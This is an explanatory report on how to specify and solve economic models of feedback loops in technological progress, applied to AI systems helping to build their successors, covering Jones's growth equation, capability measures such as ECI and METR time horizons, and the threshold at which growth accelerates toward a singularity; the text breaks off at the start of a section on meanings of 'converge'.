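# Modelling Feedback Loops in Technological Progress: How to Specify, Solve, Estimate and Test Them

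## What a feedback loop in technological progress is

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Technology has many such loops. Engineers design new computer chips on computers that run on the previous generation of chips, and machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools. Economists have modelled these loops with equations since the 1960s to work out whether the resulting progress should speed up, keep a steady pace or gradually stop. More recently, researchers have used the same equations to study artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems now do part of the work of building the next AI systems.

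In the AI feedback loop, a company trains a model, and its engineers use the model to help write the code that will train the next one. Better training code gets more out of the same chips, so the next model is more capable and helps to write even better code. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists some early and fairly minor cases: researchers have used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, to write code for new AI systems, and to run experiments that incrementally improve those systems.

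We can predict very little from the existence of such a loop alone. Suppose the first round makes training 10% more efficient. The second round starts with better tools, but the engineers have already made the easiest improvements, so it might add 12%, another 10%, or only 6%. Most of the modelling is about whether each round adds more than the last, the same amount, or less, and how long each round takes.

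### Stocks, flows and elasticities

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. If a laboratory knows 1,000 useful techniques and finds 100 more in a year, the stock is 1,000 and the flow is 100 a year. The growth rate is the flow divided by the stock, or 10% a year. If the laboratory finds another 100 techniques the following year, the flow stays the same, but the growth rate falls to about 9% because the stock is now 1,100. In this report, "acceleration" means a rising growth rate, which is much harder to achieve than a rising flow.

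An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with other inputs held fixed. If 1% more researchers bring 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

Feedback can be reinforcing or balancing. Reinforcing feedback adds to a change. For example, $1,000 in a savings account at 5% earns $50 in the first year and $52.50 in the second, because the first year's interest also earns interest. Balancing feedback works against a change. If a program uses only 50% of a chip's speed and each round of tuning removes half of the remaining waste, the gains are 25 percentage points, then 12.5, then 6.25, and tuning can at most double the program's speed.

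Real technologies usually have both kinds of loop at once, and the balancing kind can be hard to see early. Ord gives the standard example from population biology, where an effect such as overcrowding starts tiny but eventually dominates, so growth that looked exponential turns out to be the start of an S-curve. A good fit to the early data is therefore weak evidence about where the curve ends.

### Good, Romer and Jones

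The best-known claim about the AI loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The essay opens by stating that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

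The first part of the argument is hard to fault, but "unquestionably" is too strong. If each machine can design a better one, there is a chain of improvements, but we still don't know how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each would take to design. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement.

Growth economists were meanwhile working on the same problem with human researchers in place of machines. They began in the 1960s but dropped the subject for over a decade, partly because they lacked the tools to model markets with imperfect competition, according to *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004). Paul Romer revived it, starting from the idea that ideas are "nonrival". Any number of factories can use the same hard disk design at the same time, whereas a machine or a worker can only be in one place. Researchers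 can share ideas in the same way. An engineer today gets more done than one with an equally long education a century ago, because today's engineer can draw on a century of solved problems.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, turned this into an equation in which the flow of new designs is proportional to the skilled labour in research multiplied by the stock of existing designs. If the stock doubles, the same researchers produce twice as many new designs, so the growth rate stays constant for ever. Romer wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model", since it depends on new designs rising in exact proportion to old ones. He chose that proportionality because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out, and because it made the algebra easier. He said that whether they were running out was an empirical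 question.

The evidence went against him. If Romer's equation held, a country that doubled its research workforce should see its growth rate double. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies did not fit this prediction, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. In the notation that Ord and most of the AI literature use, its central equation is

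dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of the technology, and dA/dt is the flow of new ideas: how fast A is rising at a given moment.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive a researcher is.
- L is research effort, which for Jones meant the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda), the parallelisation exponent, is the elasticity of new discoveries to research effort at one moment. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as many discoveries.
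- β (beta), the diminishing-returns parameter, sets how fast proportional progress gets harder as the technology advances. With β = 0.5, once A has quadrupled, the same researchers produce twice the flow of new ideas, but from a stock four times as large, so the growth rate has halved.

Setting λ = 1 and β = 0 gives Romer's equation. When β is between 0 and 1, old ideas help people find new ones, which economists call standing on shoulders. This case confuses people because researchers can get better at finding ideas every year while the percentage growth rate of technology still falls, if the number of researchers stays the same. When β is above 1, the flow of new ideas shrinks too. Jones compares this to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

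The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that each doubling took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period as in the early 1970s. If β were 0 and λ were 1, the growth rate should have risen 18-fold. Duplication of work cannot explain all of the gap, because with β = 0 and λ as low as 0.5 the growth rate should still have risen about fourfold. In Jones's model, then, the number of researchers must keep growing to sustain steady progress, and the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows.

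### Putting AI into the equation

To apply the equation to AI, we have to choose what A stands for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. In the paper's example, developers in 2026 needed 700 times less training compute than in 2019 to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By this measure, A rose 700-fold, or roughly two and a half times a year. The figure covers only text prediction. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller count would include what models can do with their training and allow for efficiency gains that differ between small and large models.

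Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, it has six times the effective compute. It can expect about the same model as if it had used six times as much training compute with its original algorithms.

The larger change is to L. In Jones's model, researchers come from outside the loop because the population's growth rate does not depend on A. Once AI systems do research themselves, L rises along with A, because a gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more AI labour. Under Jones's equation, a fixed number of human researchers cannot sustain even steady exponential growth for any β above 0. Ord shows that the same equation, with AI labour in place of human labour, can produce accelerating growth if the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

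### Four meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

The AI loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but writers use the term for several different things. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reviews the publications since Good's and finds that most of the terms coined in this area were never used again. RSI is one of the few that caught on. Two of the nine authors sorted some of its current uses in a note for METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI.

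The loosest use covers any feedback from what AI models can do to how fast people improve them. The note lists Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy under this use. Ord also uses the term this way, deliberately including cases where humans do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon die away. The second use requires full automation, with AI carrying out the whole process of its own improvement. Favaro and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, defined the term this way in 2026. The third is what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute. The fourth is a finite-time singularity, in which the mathematical model's measure of capability goes to infinity by a definite date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this fourth use, though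 most people use the phrase more broadly.

"Recursive self-improvement" also has an older meaning. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, used it in 2008 to mean a program that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. A laboratory whose AI systems design and train a successor is doing something different, and probably slower, because the successor needs its own training run.

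None of the four current meanings describes a stage that leads to the next. Technology ordinarily involves feedback without full automation. For example, chip designers have relied on computers for decades, but people still decide what to build.

Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either, and this is the step that Good took for granted. Imagine that AI does all the research and that each doubling of efficiency doubles the research labour that the same chips supply. Imagine also that each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 24 and the third 48. No human is involved at any point, and progress gets slower and slower. Nor does acceleration have to wait for full automation. A fixed staff of human researchers could remain part of the process while the growth rate climbed, at least for a time. (Cunningham and colleagues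 draw a further line between automation and "automatability", the point at which AI could match human researchers at equal cost. Slow adoption or regulation might keep people in those jobs well after that.)

Acceleration does not always lead to a singularity. It can stop, as when a growth rate climbs from 10% to 20% a year and then stays there. Even acceleration that never stops may not be enough. Suppose that successive doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, each half as long as the last. These times sum to 24 months, so the model reaches infinity at month 24. Now suppose that they take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. These times also shrink towards zero, and the growth rate rises without bound, but their sum has no upper limit, so the technology never becomes infinite. Ord's paper emphasises this second kind of growth, which eventually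 overtakes every exponential. The power-law equations that most modellers use cannot produce it, so they make a singularity look like the automatic result of any lasting acceleration.

Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If an equation has a singularity at some time, something the modeller left out must take over before then.

RSI has so many meanings that a statement that it "has begun" could be trivial or momentous. The METR note abandons it as a technical term for this reason, and focuses instead on how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

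### The order of work

Answering that takes several steps, and a modeller usually goes through them in roughly this order:

1. Choose what to measure, and draw an arrow from each quantity to every other quantity that it affects. This has to come first because the size of an elasticity can depend on the scale chosen for capability.
2. Write the simplest loop as an equation and solve it, to find the conditions under which growth fades, holds steady or accelerates.
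3. Add the delay before an improvement comes back as greater research ability, and any ceiling on how far the technology can go.
4. Join on the other loops, such as the one in which more capable AI earns money that buys more chips.
5. Check whether some scarce input, perhaps human judgement or computing power for experiments, would hold back all the rest.
6. Estimate the parameters from data. The METR note names the hardest one: how much a gain in AI capability raises the rate of algorithmic progress.
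7. Simulate the whole model over a range of plausible values, since nobody knows the parameters well enough to trust a single run.
8. Compare the output with measured progress, and go back to the earlier steps where the two disagree.

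## Choosing what to measure and drawing the loop

Before writing any equations, a modeller has to choose which quantity represents the technology and which of the things that affect it belong inside the model. The second choice sets the model's boundary. Quantities inside the boundary respond to the loop, while quantities outside it follow a path that the modeller supplies. A laboratory's chips could go on either side, depending on the period being modelled. Over six months, the number of chips depends mainly on past orders, so it makes sense to treat it as an outside input. Over ten years, better AI earns money that buys more chips, so a model that still treated the number as an outside input would miss an important loop.

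### Candidates for the variable

Algorithmic efficiency has the advantage of being measured in units of compute. We only have to establish that an old model and a new one are equally good, so we don't need a score for how good they are.

The drawback of measuring efficiency is that it tracks the resources needed for a given capability, not how intelligent the systems are. Ord notes that a model with only efficiency gains describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, as if a laboratory kept adding researchers of the same quality. He considers this a kind of lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

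Nobody can observe efficiency directly either, so researchers usually estimate it as the growth in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could mislead with an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing. Algorithmic progress would look steady while compute kept growing, but would stop raising capability soon after compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this effect. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute, and they might have found different ones on a fixed compute budget.

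The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability more directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes it as a single score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected benchmark score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

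Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The index doesn't measure price or speed, and a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very good at its speciality.

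The time horizon is easier to picture. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people between a second and 30 hours, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and then gave them to AI models. For each model they fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(b × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. People often misread this as the length of time an AI can work on its own, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly denies.

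Nearly all the tasks involve software, and models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. The unit also depends on whom we time, since contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. Requiring 80% success makes the horizons four to six times shorter. A forum critique, *How to game the METR plot*, complains that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025" and suggests that the horizon may add little to ordinary benchmark accuracy.

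Research output is closer to what we need to measure, because research produces the next improvement. However, it is a flow, and simple counts of papers or lines of code don't distinguish a minor fix from a major discovery. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) measures research ability instead. It gives AI agents research and development tasks in computer science and records whether, and by how much, they beat a human reference solution. Its scale has an explicit unit, with every ten points multiplying the odds of success by about 2.7.

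GDP covers everything people pay for, so it suits questions about economy-wide growth. It misses much of the benefit people get from cheap or free products, and AI has so far had little measurable effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues let the output in their model be either GDP or one AI company's revenue. The choice affects where to draw the loop's boundary, because a single company can buy more chips without moving their price much, but a whole economy can't.

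### How the scale decides the shape

Ord uses chess to show that a curve's shape can depend entirely on the scale. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a program starts level with some fixed opponent and gains 40 points a year. Its Elo rating rises in a straight line. Its odds of winning grow exponentially, by about 26% a year, and reach 10 to 1 after ten years and 100 to 1 after twenty. The share of games it wins, ignoring draws, rises from 50% to 91% after ten years and 99% after twenty, so on this scale progress seems to slow almost to a stop.

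ECI works like Elo. If ECI rises linearly, exp(ECI) grows exponentially, with each point multiplying capability by about 2.7 and ten points multiplying it by 22,000. These multiples depend on the base we choose, so they don't show that a model ten points ahead is 22,000 times as intelligent. We could just as well use 2^(ECI/5), on which the same model would be four times as capable. That scale at least has a concrete interpretation, because five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when Epoch launched the index.

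Percentage growth in ECI is meaningless. A rise from 100 to 110 is 10% and a rise from 140 to 150 is 7%, but Epoch intends the two rises to be equally impressive. Epoch also chose the zero point for convenience, and moving that point would change both percentages.

A small change in how a measure is defined can greatly change its growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* redefines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so this standard is easier to meet than METR's fixed 50% success rate. Under the new definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months under METR's definition over the same period. If a model became more reliable than people at every task length, its horizon would be infinite.

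### When infinity is harmless

Ord shows that some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. One is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. A system that handles 100 requests an hour makes, on average, one mistake an hour at 99% accuracy, one every ten hours at 99.9%, and one every hundred hours at 99.99%. If it then reaches 100%, the mean time between failures becomes infinite, even though this last improvement removes only one mistake every hundred hours.

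Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning an infinity that comes from how we measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing physical became infinite there.

Ord thinks the METR time horizon is similar. A model with an infinite horizon could do tasks of any length that resemble those in the test, but it might still be bad at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* explains that a system that could complete any human task more than 80% of the time would have an infinite 80% horizon, so the model would not even need to be perfect.

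This affects forecasts. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) has an infinite horizon, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential to get there. METR (2026) calls this a good argument but warns that a well-known forecast, the AI Futures model, is highly sensitive to the speed of that growth, on which there is little data. One of the model's parameters sets how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to the same forum post, changing it from 0.92 (slightly easier) to 1 (no easier) delays the arrival of superintelligence by more than a decade, from July 2034 to after 2045. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how this measure behaves near its upper end, where nobody has any observations.

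### What survives a change of scale

Changing the capability scale doesn't affect which of two models is better, as long as the new scale keeps models in the same order. Nor does it affect how many months the best models took to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's, or the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, since measuring that rate only requires us to match models of equal capability.

Whether growth is linear, exponential or super-exponential depends on the measure chosen. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and if it grows double-exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially.

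A finite-time singularity depends less on the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one goes to infinity on a certain date, the other does too. Accuracy and mean time between failures aren't similar, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Someone who only wants to know whether there is a singularity can therefore use either ECI or exp(ECI), but switching to a measure with a ceiling could make the singularity disappear.

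Researchers can repeat an analysis with a second index to see what changes. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, did this with its hypotheses. For two of them, the results went in the same direction on ECI and two other indices. Another hypothesis was still supported when the audit switched to Elo ratings based on people's votes between chatbots, but not when it used a second index built from benchmarks.

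### Drawing the diagram

Cunningham and colleagues draw each variable as a node and add an arrow wherever one variable is an input to another. Each arrow has an elasticity. A stock and its flow get separate nodes. A triangle connects the flow to the stock because a flow takes time to accumulate, while the other links act at once.

Here is a three-node example, in which A is algorithmic efficiency, C is AI capability measured as exp(ECI), and dA/dt is the flow of algorithmic improvements:

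```
A ---(6.5)---> C ---(0.06)---> dA/dt  |>  A
A -----------(0.3)-----------> dA/dt
```

The 6.5 is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, and the other two numbers are invented. An elasticity of 6.5 means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, a smaller effect than the number might suggest. The 0.3 is the exponent 1 − β from Jones's equation, with β = 0.7.

The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it. If A rises by 1% and everything outside the diagram stays fixed, including human researchers and training compute, capability rises by 6.5%, which raises the flow of improvements by 6.5 × 0.06 = 0.39%. The direct route adds another 0.3%, so the total elasticity is E = 0.69. The stock has grown by 1% and the flow by only 0.69%, so the growth rate has fallen slightly.

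If later models are twice as useful for research, the 0.06 becomes 0.12, the route through capability contributes 0.78, and E rises to 1.08. The flow then grows by more than the stock and progress accelerates, even though neither route is strong enough to cause this on its own.

The loop's strength doesn't depend on how we scale capability. If we use exp(ECI/10) instead, the 6.5 shrinks to 0.65 and the 0.06 grows to 0.6, so their product is still 0.39. Moving the zero point of ECI multiplies C by a constant, which doesn't affect percentage changes. This makes a loop's strength more meaningful than the elasticity on any one of its arrows.

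Simple addition works only when the diagram has a single stock. If chips also accumulate, the model needs a table of elasticities between the stocks. The elasticities can change as A rises, so E describes the loop at one moment and may differ a year later.

### Why plus and minus signs aren't enough

Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, founded system dynamics in the mid-1950s to study feedback loops in companies, and later in cities and the world economy. Its practitioners often begin with a causal-loop diagram, in which each arrow links two quantities and has a plus sign if they move in the same direction or a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, and one with an odd number is balancing. According to the glossary page *Causal Loop Diagram (CLD)*, probably the most famous such diagram shows the computer model behind the 1972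 book *The Limits to Growth*, where a reinforcing loop of industrial investment pushes the world past its limits.

Richardson (1986) criticised these drawings in *Problems with causal-loop diagrams*, and Cunningham and colleagues cite him as their reason for keeping stocks and flows apart. Reading a plus as "they move in the same direction" is wrong for arrows from flows to stocks. If a laboratory's yearly discoveries fall from 100 to 50, for example, its stock of knowledge still rises. Some authors made this problem worse by labelling arrows "s" for same and "o" for opposite. A contributor to The Systems Thinker, which had itself adopted those letters, recommended going back to plus and minus for this reason. We can read a plus as "adds to", which is true of discoveries and knowledge even in a bad year.

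The signs also don't show how strong each effect is. In the three-node example, every arrow has a plus sign whether E is 0.69 or 1.08. The two causal-loop diagrams would be identical, even though growth fades when E is 0.69 and accelerates when it is 1.08. System dynamics researchers therefore normally turn the diagram into equations and simulate them before drawing conclusions.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

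So far C has been a single number, but the capabilities that help with AI research may not be the ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues split C in two. Narrow capabilities, such as making training code faster, have an arrow back to dA/dt. Broad capabilities have an arrow to economic output and none back to the research. (Money from that output could buy more chips and close another loop, but this version of the model leaves it out.)

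Only narrow capabilities count towards E, so algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while broad capabilities don't. Suppose that E is 1.08, but that each 1% rise in efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.2% less responsive to further efficiency gains, perhaps because they depend on data that is hard to collect. Adding −0.2 to E gives 0.88, which is below 1, so the percentage growth rate of broad capabilities falls even as that of algorithmic efficiency rises.

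This could happen if AI improves mainly at tasks where a computer can check the answer. These include many algorithmic improvements, since a computer can measure whether a program runs faster, and much of mathematics and programming, so even a "narrow" acceleration could be quite broad. It might also spread to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system working only on benchmarks could happen to find a much better way to learn from few examples, which would help with almost everything.

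The evidence on how closely capabilities move together is mixed. Epoch AI found that model rankings on different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.73, which suggests a strong common factor, but the correlation between single benchmarks and ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second factor, which its author called "Claudiness" because Claude models tend to be strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four parts and compares models with people on each. It puts the best models at about the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work (many-step tasks that a model carries out itself), but behind human experts in fluid intelligence.

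These correlations come from years in which training compute was growing quickly and raising most scores at once. They are weak evidence about a period in which AI-driven research on checkable tasks is the main source of progress, which is when scores would be most likely to diverge.

### Common mistakes

- Leaving out an arrow. In the example with E = 1.08, a modeller who forgot the direct arrow from A to dA/dt would get 0.78 and conclude that growth fades. If ideas were getting harder to find so quickly that this arrow was negative, forgetting it would make the loop look too strong.
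- Drawing a flow as a stock. A company that buys 100,000 chips every year has 500,000 after five years, if none wear out. If the modeller uses yearly purchases as the amount of compute, it appears to stay flat.
- Hiding an outside input inside the boundary. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, and only partly with revenue. Someone who assumed that revenue bought all the chips would credit the loop with growth that investors paid for, and would be badly wrong if the investors stopped.
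- Mixing scales. The 6.5 in the example applies to exp(ECI). If five ECI points equal one doubling of the time horizon, the same arrow has an elasticity of only about 0.9 when we measure capability by time horizon. Multiplying the 6.5 by a research effect from a study that used time horizons would make the loop look about seven times too strong.

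## Solving one loop: when growth fades, holds steady or runs away

The simplest loop has one stock, A, and one number for its strength, the total elasticity E. If each 1% rise in A raises the flow of improvements by E%, whatever the level of A, then

dA/dt = kA^E

The constant k covers everything outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = kA^(E−1). When E is below 1, the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls as A rises. When E is exactly 1, A drops out and the growth rate stays at k. When E is above 1, the growth rate rises with A.

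### How fast growth fades or runs away

The growth rate changes by (E − 1)% for each 1% rise in A, and A itself rises at the rate g. Putting these together gives dg/dt = (E − 1)g², which has a very simple solution:

1/g = 1/g₀ + (1 − E)t

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the start and t is the time in years. So 1/g changes by the same amount every year. Suppose that A starts out growing at 50% a year, which makes 1/g₀ equal to 2. (These are rates at a single moment, and a steady 50% compounds to about 65% over a full year.)

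- With E = 0.7, 1/g rises by 0.3 a year. After ten years it has gone from 2 to 5, so growth has fallen to 20% a year.
- With E = 1.1, 1/g falls by 0.1 a year and reaches zero after 20 years. At that point the growth rate is infinite, and so is A. This is the finite-time singularity.
- With E = 1.5, 1/g falls by 0.5 a year and the singularity is only four years off.

If A starts at 1, its level at time t is [1 + (1 − E)g₀t]^(1/(1−E)), or e^(g₀t) when E = 1. The table gives the growth rate and the level.

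| E | Growth rate after 2 years | A after 2 years | Growth rate after 10 years | A after 10 years | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 38% | 2.4 | 20% | 21 | 23% longer than the last |
| 1 | 50% | 2.7 | 50% | 148 | as long as the last |
| 1.1 | 56% | 2.9 | 100% | 1,024 | 7% less than the last |
| 1.5 | 100% | 4 | past the singularity | past the singularity | 29% less than the last |

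The last column follows from the rule that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. A is twice as large at every stage of the new doubling as at the same stage of the old one, so the growth rate is 2^(E−1) times what it was. With E = 1.1, the first doubling takes 1.34 years and each later one takes 93% as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 20 years.

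The first three rows are hard to tell apart after two years. After ten years, A is almost 50 times as large with E = 1.1 as with E = 0.7.

Raising k speeds up progress but doesn't change which row of the table applies. If a laboratory with E = 0.7 hires enough people to double its initial growth rate to 100%, growth still falls to 25% after ten years. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concludes from a similar model that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A well-funded laboratory with E = 0.7 can outpace a poorly funded one with E = 1.1, at least for some years.

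### When AI supplies the research labour

Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), becomes a power law of this kind once AI does the research. Let H be the amount of compute that a company uses to run AI researchers. If its AI systems become twice as efficient, the same compute does twice as much work, so research labour is L = H × A. Ord credits this step to several earlier authors, going back to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Substituting it into Jones's equation gives

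dA/dt = δ(HA)^λ A^(1−β) = δH^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With H fixed, the total elasticity is therefore E = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β or, dividing by β, when r = λ/β is larger than 1. (The division assumes that β is above 0. If ideas didn't get harder to find at all, E would be above 1 for any positive λ.)

For example, take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.2 and E = 1.1. Each time A doubles, the company has twice as much AI labour, but because some work is duplicated, this labour achieves only 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as much. The next doubling takes 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as much work, so it takes 1.41/1.52 = 93% as long as the last. If growth starts at 50% a year, the singularity comes after 20 years.

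The derivation makes the strong assumptions that AI supplies all the research labour and that labour is the only input that matters, although real research also uses compute for experiments. It also treats the efficiency of training a model and the efficiency of running it as the same. A stands for training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on running efficiency. Researchers could, for instance, find a way to train models with less compute without reducing the compute needed to run them.

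### Why diminishing returns don't settle it

More intuitively, r is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A fixed set of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI researchers are twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two.

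Suppose first that each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two AI researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows.

Now suppose that each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. Two AI researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and the third doubling takes just over a month. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

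In both versions, ideas get harder to find and the workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency. Progress therefore slows if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time, and speeds up if it less than doubles. In the slowing version r is about 0.63, and in the accelerating one it is about 1.71.

Even a runaway loop can have diminishing returns, so a sceptic has to show more than that AI research has them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the direct elasticity of new ideas to existing ones, 1 − β, is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms give similar results. That evidence concerns only β, so it doesn't show whether a workforce that grows with A could offset the diminishing returns.

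Believers have the opposite problem, because Good's argument covers only the workforce. Both sides need to estimate the ratio of λ to β from data.

### The same threshold in different symbols

Authors write the threshold in several ways, but for a single loop with fixed outside inputs they are all the same condition.

Cunningham and colleagues start from the total elasticity and then rearrange it. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises total research effort by f%, because more efficient AI does more of the work. In the AI case above, f was 1. In general, E = 1 − β + λf, and the condition E > 1 becomes

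(λ/β) × f > 1

They call λ/β the return to research, and they split f into two elasticities, one for how much efficiency raises capability and one for how much capability raises research effort. The rearranged version differs in size from E, but the two always cross 1 together. In the previous section's three-node diagram, E was 0.69. The rearranged version divides the 0.39 from the route through capability by β, which was 0.7, to give 0.56. Doubling the strength of that route raises E to 1.08 and the rearranged version to 1.11.

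Burtsev uses a "reproduction number", a term familiar from epidemics, which grow when each case causes more than one new case. It is χa/σ, where

- a is how much a gain in AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way,
- χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system,
- σ (sigma) is how fast further progress gets harder.

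He measures capability on a logarithmic scale. If we take his variable to be the logarithm of A and ignore delays, then χa corresponds to λ in the fully automated case and σ corresponds to β. The reproduction number is then λ/β, which is r.

Burtsev's version concerns a slightly different question, whether a small lead grows. For example, two laboratories might follow the same equation, with one starting 10% ahead and the other initially growing at 50% a year. After ten years, the lead would have shrunk to about 4% if E = 0.7 and grown to 21% if E = 1.1.

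| Source | Quantity that must exceed 1 | In Jones's notation, with AI doing all the research | Value if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | r | λ/β | 1.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | total elasticity | 1 + λ − β | 1.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, rearranged | return to research × the elasticities around the loop | λ/β | 1.2 |
| Burtsev | χa/σ | λ/β | 1.2 |
| Ord | r | 1 + λ − β | 1.1 |

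The letter r is easy to misread because its meaning varies between papers. Ord uses it for the exponent we call E, whereas Forethought uses it for λ/β. A reader who mistook Forethought's r of 1.2 for Ord's exponent would put the singularity in our example 10 years away instead of 20. Burtsev's paper also uses r, λ and β, but not with the meanings used here. In that paper, r is the baseline pace of research, λ is the rate at which a small lead grows or shrinks, and β describes how progress slows near a ceiling.

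Although r and E cross 1 together, they can be very different distances from it, because E − 1 = β(r − 1). With λ = 0.15 and β = 0.05, r is 3 but E is only 1.1, the same as in the example with r = 1.2, and the singularity is just as far off. We can therefore use an estimate of r to tell which side of the threshold we are on, but we also need β to know how fast growth will change. Forethought's examples avoid the need for a separate estimate of β by ignoring duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ = 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

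### Three meanings of "converge"

People sometimes say that a feedback loop will "converge" and mean quite different things.

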